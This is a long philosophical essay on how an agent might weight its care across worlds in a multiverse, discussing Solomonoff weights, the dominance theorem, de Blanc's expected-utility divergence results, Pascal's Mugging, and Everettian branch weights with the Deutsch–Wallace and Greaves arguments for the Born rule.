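Dai suggested a more literal form of equal treatment, in which one cares about everybody equally and says that there are more copies of the people in simple worlds. This would answer the charge of favouritism if the multiverse really consisted of universal computers running on random tapes, and if repeated runs of a life each count. But it adds a claim about what exists. Garrabrant declined to talk about "more copies" because his multiverse has no measure except the one he assigns.

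Another participant tried to get the same result by counting each world once. For any simple set of laws, there are countless variants with a tiny exception, such as two photons that produce a third when they collide at a particular place and time. The inhabitants would almost certainly never notice, so worlds that look simple should be very common. A critic replied that one can just as easily write exceptions that create giant black holes, and that nobody had shown that hidden exceptions outnumber obvious ones. The critic also used the even and odd numbers to show that such comparisons fail for infinite collections. Garrabrant rejected the starting point because he thought counting each world once makes sense only if there are finitely many.

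Garrabrant's defence meets part of the charge, since he can't be neglecting a majority if there isn't one. But he hasn't shown that simplicity weighting is uniquely fair, and he didn't claim to have a full justification. He told Dai that other minds would use other measures and that his own reason was not very satisfying, though as good as any other explanation of where a person's values come from. His position allows an agent to care in proportion to Solomonoff weight, whereas the tracking view says that an agent ought to.

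### One disorderly event

Benya found Garrabrant's picture more plausible than the alternatives and agreed that simpler worlds matter more, but disagreed about how much more. In one thought experiment, you finish an article on this subject and hear a bell, then a voice announcing that you live in a mathematical multiverse without a measure. Everyone on Earth who is awake and able to hear hears it too. If every possible experience occurs, this one is about to happen to somebody exactly like you.

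Suppose adding this event to an otherwise simple world takes 1,000 extra bits. Strict Solomonoff weighting then divides that world's importance by 2^1,000, or about 10^301. Benya cares somewhat less about a world in which the voice speaks, but nowhere near that much less. Its people have the same lives as everyone else, apart from this one event.

This difference matters for a plan that Benya proposes. Until something obviously disorderly happens, an agent acts as if there were a real difference between worlds that exist and worlds that don't (or exist less), tries to work out what that difference could be, and avoids acts that would be fatal if there is one. After a single disorderly event, such as the voice, the agent acts on the view that all worlds exist equally.

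The plan is a hedge. If worlds do differ in existence, an agent who follows it does the right thing from the start. If they don't, the agent does the wrong thing in all the simple worlds, where the voice never speaks, and the right thing in the worlds where it does. How good a hedge this is depends on how much the worlds where the voice speaks count.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose we are 60% confident that no measure exists. Whichever hypothesis is true, acting on it in every world earns 100 points and acting on the other earns none. If there is no measure, 55 of those points come from simple worlds and 45 from worlds with one disorderly event. The plan then scores 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 45 = 67. Acting from the start as if there were no measure scores 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the plan is better, even though it begins by acting on the less likely hypothesis.

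With strict Solomonoff weights, practically all of the 100 points are in the simple worlds, and the 45 points become about 10^−299. The plan scores 40, and acting as if there were no measure still scores 60. Someone who never switched would also score 40, so the instruction to switch after hearing the voice is pointless, because it affects only worlds that count for almost nothing.

The plan can fail even if many different events could trigger the switch, because their combined weight may still be far too small to matter. If there were 2^900 such events, each taking 1,000 bits to specify, together they would have 2^−100 of the weight of the simple world, compared with 2^−1,000 for a single event.

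Benya concedes that the hedge is worth having only if the two hypotheses recommend different acts, and suggests research into the foundations of mathematics as an example. The idea of "all possible programs" might contain a hidden contradiction, so that no program computes the experience of seeing pumpkins fall from the sky. Benya gives this only a small chance of being right. But if it were, people wouldn't need simplicity weights to explain why they can ignore the pumpkins, and somebody who had always acted on the measureless view would never have looked into it.

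Garrabrant said that his first reaction had been much the same, but that on reflection he might really care about simplicity that much. The tapes for a simple world differ only in bits that the computer never reads, so they are like a million copies of one good thing, and a million different good things seem better. He suspected that this intuition about diminishing returns makes sense within one universe but misleads us when we compare universes that can't interact. Benya answered that variety was not the point. A world with one strange event still seems "pretty simple", even though its shortest program is long. That seems right. Garrabrant also assumed that a world's share of the tapes shows how much its people should count, which was the weak step in his argument.

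A defender of Solomonoff weight has a better reply. The event seems simple because people can describe it in a sentence, using words like "bell" and "voice". On a universal computer with those concepts built in, describing it might take ten bits, and the discount would be a factor of about 1,000. Benya was assuming a computer that most people would consider simple. But somebody who chooses the computer to make the discounts feel right is using their concern for worlds to set the weights, so the weights can't also justify that concern. Dai commented on the post that a finite brain can't spread its care in a way too different from some universal prior. That explains why simplicity appeals to us, but it doesn't show that we should care more about simple worlds.

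### Values chosen to fit the theory

One reader raised a different kind of objection, to the move from beliefs to values, by asking Garrabrant why he didn't walk into a casino and care really hard about winning. Garrabrant answered much as Dai had answered a similar question about lottery tickets. He said that he doesn't care only about the worlds where he wins and doesn't want to start.

Daniel Kokotajlo strengthened the objection in the discussion below Benya's post. He had tried to believe in a measureless multiverse two years before, and this argument had stopped him. Suppose a man believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter, and that the universe is so big that everything physically possible happens somewhere in it. Infinitely many copies of him therefore live in solar systems with such a teapot. When astronomers find nothing, he says that he assigns most of the measure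 to those copies. He insists that he values every person equally and has only chosen a measure, as Garrabrant does.

Kokotajlo asked for a principled difference between the two cases. Garrabrant said there was none, at least objectively, and compared the matter to ethics. He thinks killing is bad, and he doesn't think it would become acceptable if he changed his mind. He likewise thinks simple things are more important, and that they would remain so even if he stopped thinking it.

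This explains why Garrabrant needn't adopt the teapot believer's weights, but it doesn't answer the objection. Kokotajlo argued that almost any theory can fit ordinary conduct if its defender may adjust his values. The fact that a measureless multiverse "adds up to normality" is then no evidence for it. Garrabrant could reply that his weights follow a general rule, while the teapot believer made his up for a single purpose. But that reply appeals to a preference for simplicity, which the teapot believer doesn't share. Kokotajlo allowed that the theory may have other advantages. One is that it doesn't have to explain what reality fluid is.

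Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone really cares more about simple worlds. He thought that Garrabrant would have said every world was equally important before learning about the problem, and would gladly go back to valuing each world equally if somebody proved that an objective measure favouring simple worlds exists. This suggests that Garrabrant wishes he valued simplicity because it would save the theory.

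Garrabrant accepted the prediction but not the conclusion. He said each world has one weight, which can be subjective or objective. He sets it himself only because he thinks there is no correct measure to find. If he found one, he would use it in place of his own and wouldn't count simplicity twice. This is a reasonable reply. An executor who divides an estate equally because there is no will would follow the will if it turned up, and that wouldn't mean her commitment to equal shares had been insincere.

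Kokotajlo thought this defence probably wouldn't work for someone who valued worlds or people directly rather than through a measure. So the defence shows only that a person can sincerely use simplicity weights as a stand-in for a missing measure. But the speaker in the dialogue made a stronger claim, that simple worlds are more beautiful and more important in themselves, and would have thought so even if ours were the only world that existed. Someone with that preference should keep it after discovering an objective measure.

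It is also unclear where the preference comes from. One reader argued that evolution would have fitted our minds to our ancestors' world, and that nothing would have made us care about all possible worlds according to their simplicity. Garrabrant answered that such concern makes no difference to what we do about worlds we can't affect, so evolution wouldn't have removed it. That explains how the preference could survive, but not how anyone came to have it. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Benya's post, suggested more modestly that evolution eliminated minds that expected the unprecedented and left ones that expect simple things. He acknowledged relying on his own preference for simplicity in choosing this explanation over one involving magic.

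In his last objection, Kokotajlo imagines a society that has learned to calculate what different simplicity weightings predict. People disagree about which weighting to use, and the weightings predict different results for an experiment in a huge particle collider. On Garrabrant's view, this is a disagreement about values, so running the experiment can't resolve it. The people whose weighting predicted the wrong result would say that they must live in a more complicated world than the ones they cared about most, and that they had never predicted otherwise. Garrabrant didn't reply to this objection.

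Part of a reply follows from his own view. Suppose one group gives 90% of its care to worlds where the collider finds a new particle, and another group gives those worlds 10%. The collider finds nothing. Both groups will stop designing instruments to study the particle, because their choices now normally affect only worlds with that result. The first group will also be surprised, which on this view means only that it has reason to regret preparing for the wrong result.

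The reply doesn't cover what the first group should think about its weighting. If the weights were beliefs about which laws are likely, a long run of such failures would give the group's members a reason to doubt their idea of simplicity. But if the weights only express what the members care about, even losing every bet for a century would give them no reason to change the weights.

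## What a finite agent can care about

Even if no experience can correct an agent's weights, the agent's size may still constrain them. Wei Dai argued in a comment on Benya's post that a finite brain can't distribute its care too differently from some universal prior.

Dai was drawing an analogy with forecasting. As he understands it, the original case for Solomonoff's method was that the universal prior is close enough to the right prior, whatever that is, for its forecasts to become right after enough observations. The case was not that the universal prior is itself the right one, which would be hard to show when it depends on an arbitrary choice of computer. Dai thinks simplicity weights appeal to people as values for a similar reason. They can't be too far from our own weights, so an agent that uses them looks fairly reasonable to us "even though it's actually using the wrong values from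 our perspective".

He therefore warned against treating Solomonoff weight as a norm. He found it just as plausible that we have, or should have, some other distribution of care, and that the universal prior distracts us from finding it. This is the limit view, and how much it explains depends on how tightly an agent's size constrains its care.

### The dominance theorem

Suppose a program of k bits computes an agent's weights. Given a description x of any world, the program outputs the weight w(x), and the weights of all the worlds add up to at most 1. The dominance theorem then gives, for every x,

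w(x) ≤ C × 2^k × m(x),

where m(x) is the Solomonoff weight of x and C is a constant that depends on the universal computer but not on the agent or the world. Hutter and colleagues credit the theorem to Levin. It also covers weights that a program can only approach from below, as m itself is. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* gives the same bound for weights on how a sequence begins.

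To see why the theorem holds, suppose an agent gives half of its care to world A and a quarter each to worlds B and C. Coin flips can reproduce these weights if 0 stands for A, 10 for B and 11 for C. For more complicated weights, we can read the flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, give each world a segment of that interval as long as its weight, and output the world whose segment contains the number.

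If a universal computer runs on random coin flips, the chance that the first k flips spell out the agent's program is 2^−k. (The flips must also spell out a fixed instruction to use the program in this way, and C allows for that.) The flips after that make the computer output x with probability w(x). Since m(x) counts every way of producing x, it is at least about 2^−k × w(x), and rearranging gives the theorem. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) divides the proof in a similar way, showing that each such weighting is produced by some machine running on random bits and that a universal machine dominates every machine of that kind.

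Since m(x) is roughly 2^−K(x), the agent can give a world x at most a fraction of about 2^(k − K(x)) of its care. An agent can therefore care a great deal about a particular world only if its values contain most of the information needed to describe that world.

### An agent with 1,000 bits of values

Suppose k is 1,000, and ignore the constant C. This agent can put 0.99 of its care on a world whose shortest program is 900 bits long. Its own program contains the world's program, which leaves 100 bits for an instruction to give that world nearly everything. The agent can give almost nothing to a 300-bit world, even though that world's Solomonoff weight is about 2^600 (roughly 10^180) times that of the 900-bit world.

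The description of a 5,000-bit world doesn't fit into the agent's values, so the agent can give that world at most about 2^(1,000 − 5,000) = 2^−4,000 of its care, or around 10^−1204.

So the theorem limits how much an agent can care about each complicated world, but it doesn't require the agent to care about any particular world. The limit applies to each world separately, so an agent can still give nearly all its care to complicated worlds. For example, it could give every string of 5,000 bits the same weight and everything else none. This rule is very short, and few strings of that length have a description much shorter than themselves, so nearly all the worlds it favors are complicated. The agent stays within the bound because each string gets only 2^−5,000. Dai's comment doesn't mention such cases, but they follow from the inequality.

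An agent with computable weights has to neglect some fairly simple history. Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963, and Neth uses it against Solomonoff forecasting. It also applies to care if the agent's weights cover infinitely long histories and add up to exactly 1. We build a history one bit at a time, starting with a 0. At each step, we compare the agent's care for histories that continue with 0 and with 1, and choose a bit that gets no more than half. After 5,001 bits, the agent gives at most 2^−5,000 of its care to histories that begin this way, and each further bit at least halves that share.

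Yet the history has a short program, made up of the agent's own 1,000 bits and an instruction to keep choosing the bit the agent favours less. If the instruction takes 50 bits, the Solomonoff weight of histories that begin this way never falls below 2^−1,050. By bit 5,001, the agent's care for them is at least 2^3,950 times smaller than their Solomonoff weight, and the gap grows forever. So Dai's claim that a finite brain can't differ too much from a universal prior is true in only one direction.

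Dai's analogy with forecasting also has the earlier problem that no stream of data corrects weights of care. According to the forum post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, if a computer could reproduce a person's forecasts, that person can't beat Solomonoff's method by more than a constant in accumulated logarithmic score. If the person's method takes 1,000 bits to describe, the constant is about 1,000 bits, which averages a thousandth of a bit per forecast over a million forecasts. But when an agent chooses which of two worlds to help, the full 1,000 bits, a factor of 2^1,000 in weight, can affect that single choice.

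### Does the bound constrain people?

Nobody knows how many bits it would take to write down a person's values. If it takes a billion, which is only 125 megabytes, the ceiling is above 1 for every world with a program shorter than a billion bits, so it doesn't limit how much the person can care about any of those worlds. A world with simple laws and a simple beginning probably needs far fewer bits than that. The theorem therefore allows a person to divide their care among all such worlds in almost any proportions, so the brain's finite size can't explain why the simpler ones seem more important.

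Dai could reply that people don't use a billion bits to rank universes. Most of what a brain stores concerns faces, words, places and the like, and its rule for ranking universes may be short. That is plausible, but it changes the explanation. The constraint would then come from how little people have thought about other universes, and someone who thought about them more could adopt a longer rule.

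People also probably don't assign weights to complete worlds at all. Vladimir Nesov argued in the discussion of Benya's post that a thinker has only a map of the world. The map contains events, such as rain tomorrow, and the thinker acts the same way in every world where it has the same map. He also found it unclear what it means for a program to describe a world. If Nesov is right, people care about events, and each event covers a huge number of complete histories. As the example of the 5,000-bit strings shows, a ceiling on each history does little to limit the total for a large group of them.

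An agent can also care about a complicated world without being able to describe it, just as a man can love his home town without being able to list its streets. The agent may care only about "this world", meaning whichever one it inhabits. Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long and its world takes a million bits to describe. The agent gives this world all of its care, although the theorem seems to allow at most a 2^−999,000 share.

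The theorem still holds, because which world the agent cares about depends on its surroundings as well as its program. An identical agent elsewhere would care about a different world. This kind of care, which Dai's comment doesn't discuss, limits the theorem to agents whose programs fix a weight for every world in advance. An updateless agent does this, since it settles its weights before it observes anything. Most people's attachments grew out of contact with particular people and places, so they weren't fixed in advance.

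### Must care add up to a finite total?

The theorem also assumes that the weights have a finite total, which an agent's finite size doesn't guarantee. A small program could contain the rule "count every world equally", but that rule gives an infinite total when applied to infinitely many worlds, so the theorem doesn't apply.

An agent with this rule can't rank every act by a weighted sum, but it can compare acts that differ in only finitely many worlds by adding up the differences. For example, it can tell that saving a life in one world and changing nothing elsewhere is good. The requirement of a finite total comes from wanting one sum that can rank all acts. That is reasonable to want from a decision theory, but the requirement doesn't come from a limit on what a brain can contain.

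Even weights with a finite total may not be enough, because the value of what happens in a world can grow faster than the world's weight shrinks. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pascal's Mugging* illustrates this with a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. But a short program can compute 3^^^^3, so the number adds few bits to the description of a world. The magic powers may add a great many, and Yudkowsky accepts that this makes the stranger's story extremely improbable. The improbability hardly matters, because even if we multiplied 3^^^^3 by a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in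 the Bible and then a 1, the result would be practically the same number.

An agent who believes that every computable world exists can't dismiss the stranger as a liar, because he is telling the truth in some world. If the agent gives each world its Solomonoff weight and counts each person in a world equally, that world seems to dominate the decision.

One commenter objected that paying could just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities should cancel. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. Yudkowsky argued that the two possibilities would have to cancel exactly, because even a tiny imbalance becomes enormous when multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives. He had no solution, but he would sooner have doubted his grasp of rationality than handed over five dollars on these grounds. He inferred that his mind doesn't follow Solomonoff's logic, at least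 as he had described it. That fits Dai's suspicion that we actually distribute our care in some other way.

### De Blanc's theorems

The problem is more general than any particular threat. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (Peter de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment and gets back a number on which its utility depends. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations so far, and some positive computable function sets a lower limit on those probabilities. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of sending any number it hasn't yet tried is undefined.

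The proof uses a function B, defined from a list of all programs. B(j) is the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs when given the new input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, so no program can compute it. For each j, de Blanc uses the program that outputs B(j) to build an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen. That environment's response to the new input has a utility with an absolute value of at least B(j).

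This environment may be very improbable, but its probability has a computable lower bound. The reciprocal of that bound is also computable, and B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, the product of the environment's probability and its utility has an absolute value of at least 1. The expected utility is a sum with infinitely many such terms, so it can't converge to a finite value.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. Under similar assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined or infinite, and it is always undefined if utility is unbounded both above and below. Gathering evidence doesn't help, because any finite set of observations is consistent with infinitely many of the environments that cause the problem.

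Both theorems assume that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his later paper, and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. The theorems therefore don't apply directly to an altruist who cares about people in other worlds.

However, we can adapt the construction to populations. Let L(n) be the largest number that any program of up to n bits prints before halting. Specifying a world with L(n) inhabitants takes about n bits for the number, plus a fixed number for simple laws and an instruction to create that many people. So the world's weight is at least a fixed fraction of 2^−n, and L(n) grows much faster than 2^n. If the multiverse contains all these worlds, its total population is infinite even after we multiply each world's population by its Solomonoff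 weight.

This extension is a serious problem for the tracking view if each of a world's inhabitants counts equally. The resulting sums can fail to converge, in which case they can't rank acts. The extension isn't in de Blanc's papers.

### Ways to keep the total finite

De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest remedy, which guarantees that expected utility converges. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI, an idealized agent that plans with Solomonoff weights, to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means roughly that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. When only finitely many observations are possible at each step, a continuous utility function is also bounded.

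A bound has a moral drawback. If lives beyond the first trillion in a world add no value, then killing a billion people in a world of two trillion makes no difference. A gradual limit would avoid the abrupt cut-off, but the deaths would still count for very little in a populous enough world.

De Blanc also mentions excluding some computable environments or using an uncomputable utility function. For example, if utility equals the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives, it is unbounded but its expected value is finite. Nobody would want those values, but the example shows that the theorem needs its assumptions.

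Yudkowsky considered penalizing computations that use a lot of time or memory. The Speed prior, which halves a world's weight when its running time doubles, shows how this could work. Creating N people takes at least N steps, so a world with an n-bit program and N inhabitants has a weight of at most about 2^−n divided by N. The inhabitants' combined contribution is therefore at most about 2^−n, however many there are, and by Kraft's inequality the sum of these contributions over all programs is finite.

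Yudkowsky called the penalty a hack and asked whether it was true. If costly computations really are less likely, he wondered, should he conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop? On the caring reading, the penalty doesn't have to be true, because it expresses how much the agent cares. But then the agent has to defend it as a value, and it is a strange one. The most that a world can count depends on the length of its program, however many people live there. (Another way to get a finite total is to put weights on places and times within a world.)

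Each of these remedies can make the sum finite, and if the agent's complete pattern of care is also computable, the dominance theorem applies to that pattern. But an agent adopts a remedy to compare acts by a single sum, so the bound applies only to agents that want such a sum. The limit view is therefore more conditional than Dai's remark about finite brains suggests.

### From a limit to a norm

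Suppose an agent does meet all the conditions. Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it. An agent with 1,000 bits of values can't give half of its care to one particular 5,000-bit world, so it has no duty to. The principle rules out this duty but doesn't establish another. Similarly, a charity with a million pounds has no duty to give one village two million, but that doesn't settle how it should divide the million it has.

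The principle does not imply that an agent should keep its care in proportion to the ceilings. At most, one could turn the limit into a rule against exceeding it, which would be pointless because nobody can exceed it.

"Ought implies can" is more troublesome for the tracking view. No program can compute Solomonoff weight, and Neth finds it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. If so, nobody can care about worlds in exact proportion to their Solomonoff weight, and nobody has a duty to do so.

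A defender of the tracking view can answer that we should come as close to the measure as possible, but this doesn't settle which approximation to use. People do often aim at ideals they can't reach, and Neth quotes Solomonoff, who thought his measure could serve as a "gold standard" for induction despite being uncomputable. But Putnam's construction shows that every computable approximation underweights some history by an ever-growing factor, and Neth adds that two computable approximations may never agree, however much data they share. Two agents could therefore both follow the defender's advice and still disagree forever about which histories matter.

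A better argument for the tracking view starts from moral uncertainty. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that a universal weighting exists by mixing weightings. The proof lists all the weightings that a program can approach from below, gives each a positive share so that the shares add up to no more than 1, and takes the weighted sum. The mixture dominates every weighting on the list, because it gives each world at least the care that weighting would give it, multiplied by the weighting's share.

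The notes are purely mathematical, but the construction suggests that an agent that doesn't know which weighting is morally right could hedge by adopting the mixture. It would give at least some weight to every world that has weight under the right weighting. The mixture is itself a universal prior, so the agent would end up tracking something like Solomonoff weight.

This protects the agent very little. If the right weighting takes 1,000 bits to specify, its share of the mixture might be 2^−1,000. If that weighting assigns 0.99 of its care to a world, the mixture guarantees that world only 0.99 × 2^−1,000. A forecaster can accept such a small starting share for a hypothesis because the share will grow as the hypothesis forecasts successfully. But no observation increases the share of a morally better weighting, as the people who disagreed about the particle collider found.

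An uncertain agent also has no obvious reason to include every weighting that a program can produce. One of these gives weight only to worlds whose descriptions begin with a thousand zeros. Dividing her care among the few weightings she finds plausible, and continuing to think about which is best, seems more sensible. Dai recommends working on more basic questions first. Humans aren't agents with built-in utility functions, so he thinks we need to understand what it means for us to have certain values, and what would make them the values we should have.

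### Which universal computer?

Changing the universal computer can reverse which of two worlds weighs more, as in the example of the 300-bit and 310-bit worlds. This is a serious problem for the tracking view, which is meant to guide agents' choices. Two people who use different computers and can save only one of the worlds may disagree about which to save, and the tracking view gives no grounds for calling either of them mistaken.

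You can easily construct a computer that gives extra weight to a particular world, like the one with Bigfoot built into its language. Suppose a computer prints the history of your favourite world when its input begins with 0, and when the input begins with 1 it runs the rest as a program on an ordinary universal computer. This computer is also universal, since it can run any program by adding one bit to its input, but it gives your favourite world a Solomonoff weight of at least 1/2.

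Preferring a simple computer doesn't settle which one to use, because how simple a computer is depends on which other computer we measure it with. The measure is the length of the program the other computer needs to imitate it, and by its own standard every universal computer is as simple as possible. Someone who thinks measure is degree of existence could claim that one computer is objectively correct, but would have to explain how anyone could identify it. If measure is instead how much the agent cares, the agent's values already determine the choice of computer, so telling the agent to follow the resulting weights adds very little.

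The limit view mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing one universal computer. The dominance theorem holds for every universal computer, and Neth points out that the weights from any two of them dominate each other. Each computer gives a ceiling on how much an agent can care about a world, with its own values of k, K(x) and the constant C. These ceilings can all hold at once, even though recommendations from different computers can conflict, and the lowest ceiling is the effective limit.

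The figure of 2^−4,000 for the 5,000-bit world left out the constant C. If C were as large as 2^4,000, that calculation would give no limit at all. C should be far smaller on an ordinary computer, though the theorem doesn't define which computers are ordinary. The theorem is most informative when a world is so much more complicated than the agent's values that no reasonable constant could offset the difference.

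The choice of computer is a more serious problem for Dai's explanation of why simplicity weights look reasonable to us. He claimed only that our care must be close to some universal prior, and we can build one to suit any agent whose weights are computable and add up to 1. We can use a computer that picks a world at random according to the agent's own weights when its input begins with 0, and behaves like an ordinary universal computer when the input begins with 1. Every world's Solomonoff weight on this machine is at least half the weight the agent gives it. The same construction works for an agent that cares only about worlds with purple pumpkins. If people find simple worlds more important than pumpkin worlds, the explanation has to be something more specific about human minds than their being finite.

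## Branches of the quantum state

Quantum mechanics comes with its own weights, whereas in the cases so far somebody had to choose the weights or the computer that produces them. Physicists have tested the quantum weights in many experiments. Suppose a measurement can find a particle either "up" or "down". The particle's quantum state gives each outcome a number called an amplitude. By the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the square of the amplitude's size. If the amplitudes are about 0.95 and 0.32, the probabilities are 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down.

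In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that both outcomes occur. On his theory, the particle, the instrument and the experimenter become parts of one quantum state with two components. In one component the experimenter sees the instrument read "up", and in the other the experimenter sees it read "down". Traces of the outcome then spread through the surroundings, a process called decoherence, and the two components practically stop affecting each other. Each component is a branch, and its squared amplitude is its branch weight. Since both branches are real, the "up" branch's weight of 0.9 can't be the chance that up will happen instead of down, and it is unclear what else it could be.

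Counting each branch once, regardless of weight, can make the value of a bet depend on events that have nothing to do with it. Suppose the up branch has weight 0.9 and the down branch 0.1, and a bet wins $10 in the up branch and loses $10 in the down branch. Counting branches makes the bet worth nothing. Now add a second instrument, which switches on only in the up branch and measures something with nine outcomes of equal weight. The up branch splits into nine branches of weight 0.1 each, so the bet wins in nine branches out of ten and is worth an average of (9 × 10 − 1 × 10)/10 = 8 dollars. If the second instrument had switched on in the down branch instead, the bet would be worth −8 dollars. Somebody who uses the weights values the bet at 8 dollars in all three cases, because the second instrument never changes the total weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

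### An agent with several futures

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that a rational agent cares about all her future branches in proportion to their weights. Her example is Alice, who knows the quantum state and is about to measure a particle. One later person will see up, another will see down, and each will continue Alice's life in the way that anyone continues their own from one day to the next. Alice knows all of this, so Greaves thinks there is no further fact for her to be uncertain about. For Greaves, asking which of the two Alice will become is like asking exactly where an electron is when it has no exact position. Some defenders of Everett's theory, including the philosophers Simon Saunders and David Wallace, think instead that Alice should feel uncertain about what she will see, because nobody can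 expect to see up and down at once.

Decision theory normally advises people who don't know what will happen. Greaves thinks it can also advise Alice. Greaves follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that to care about your own future is to care about later people with the right mental and causal connections to you. Alice will have two such successors, so she has reason to care about both and needs to know how to trade off their interests.

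Greaves imagines that Alice can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, her up successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, nobody eats anything. Suppose the olives are as bad as the chocolate is good. Then she should sign only if she cares more about her down successor. If the up branch has weight 0.9 and the down branch 0.1, signing is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so she shouldn't. The weights enter the calculation as probabilities would in an ordinary decision, but they measure how much she cares about each branch.

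This is a caring measure, but a much stricter one than Dai's, because Greaves thinks a rational agent has to use the branch weights, whereas Dai let an agent choose its own. That requirement is the tracking view applied to one's own successors, and it needs an argument.

### From symmetry to the Born rule

The physicist David Deutsch published such an argument in 1999, and Wallace later brought out its hidden assumptions. The agent chooses among bets on quantum measurements, where each bet specifies a state, a quantity to measure on it and a prize for each outcome. As Greaves sets it out, the argument makes three kinds of assumption about a rational agent:

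- Its preferences satisfy the usual axioms of decision theory. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It also prefers a bet that does better in some branches and no worse in any, an axiom called Dominance.
- It is indifferent between two mathematical descriptions of the same physical situation. This is Physicality.
- It doesn't care how an instrument measures the chosen quantity, provided that the state and the prizes stay the same. This is Measurement Neutrality.

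The argument starts with two branches of equal weight. Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, illustrates it with a simple universe that has branches but no weights. (He keeps this unpublished paper online as a record and warns readers not to assume that he still endorses it.) An agent can take $1,000 if an atom decays or $1,000 if it doesn't. Right after the payment, a machine destroys every trace of the decay and of the bet. Whichever bet the agent chose, the future now contains one branch where the agent is richer and one where it isn't. Both bets lead to the same future, so the agent has no reason to prefer either and must count the branches equally. The same conclusion holds without the machine, because the agent never cared about the traces.

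In quantum mechanics, the two futures are identical only if the branches have equal amplitudes. Otherwise, one bet leaves the money in the heavier branch and the other in the lighter one. The same kind of reasoning shows that each of ten branches of equal weight should count for a tenth.

To extend this to weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the experimenter links the particle to a second system with ten possible states. Nine of these states are paired with up and one with down, and each of the ten combinations has a weight of 0.1. Measuring the second system produces ten branches of equal weight, nine of which contain the outcome up, so up counts for 0.9. This procedure also measures the particle, so by Measurement Neutrality, up must still count for 0.9 when the experimenter measures the particle directly and only two branches result. A similar construction works for any fraction, and further steps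 cover irrational weights.

Greaves accepts that the proof is valid but thinks her own reading makes its last assumption harder to defend. If Alice were waiting to find out which single outcome she would see, she would have little reason to care how the instrument works. On Greaves's reading, the indirect method gives Alice a future with ten branches and the direct method gives her one with two. An "egalitarian", who cares equally about each successor, will accept 0.9 for the indirect method but insist on 0.5 for the direct one. Telling the egalitarian that the method is irrelevant just assumes that she is wrong.

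In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2003), Wallace suggested starting instead from Equivalence, the principle that an agent gives the same importance to any two outcomes with the same total weight. Greaves found it hard to see why anyone who didn't already find the Born rule plausible would accept this. An egalitarian wouldn't accept it, since two outcomes of equal weight can contain different numbers of branches.

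### Why Greaves rejects counting

Greaves herself argues against the egalitarian that there is no such thing as the number of branches. Decoherence separates branches only approximately, and dividing the quantum state slightly differently can change their number enormously while hardly changing the total weight of the branches where the outcome is up. There is also no exact point at which two slightly different histories become two branches. Many processes that cause branching also involve continuous quantities such as position, so the branches don't form a list one could count.

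Wallace adds that a desire for as many successors as possible would be hard to act on, because the person would have to keep track of every event that causes branching, including unnoticed radioactive decays, over the whole future of the universe. He compares this to wanting to date only people with a prime number of atoms in their bodies. Nobody could do anything to bring such a date closer, so something else would have to guide the search, and it is doubtful that the person really has the desire.

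Greaves rejects Measurement Neutrality as a starting point and treats the Born rule as close to a basic principle. On her view, rational concern for one's future in a branching universe just means caring more about heavier branches, much as self-interest just means caring about the person one will be tomorrow. She concedes that an agent who ignores weight is consistent. Such agents tend to die out in the high-weight branches, but they don't care about that. The appeal to evolution in Dai's exchange with Finney ran into the same problem.

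To make the principle more intuitive, Greaves suggests saying that there is "less of" a successor with low weight. She doesn't call the successor less real, because she thinks that being real is all or nothing. The philosopher David Albert's counterexample uses a similar phrase. His agent cares more about the branches in which he is fatter, because there is more of him there. The rule is silly, but it shows that "more of me" doesn't by itself give a reason to care. Fatness can also change over time within a branch. If a fat successor later goes on a diet, the agent has to decide which day's fatness counts, and that decision may change which bet he should take now. Branch weight doesn't have this problem, because dieting doesn't affect it and, when a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one.

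### Other ways to treat one's successors

The physicist Adrian Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, lists several strategies that use branch weights without maximizing a weighted sum. Suppose Alice can choose among three bets before her measurement:

| Bet | Up successor (0.9) | Down successor (0.1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamble | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Long shot | 0 | 40 | 4 |

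An agent who weights successors by the Born rule chooses the gamble. One who gives priority to the worst-off successor chooses the safe bet, and an "elitist" who wants the best possible future self to exist somewhere chooses the long shot. Kent argues that each strategy has a clear motive and that calling the last two irrational is dogma. The axioms of decision theory exclude them, but he thinks the axioms only restate a preference for weighted sums.

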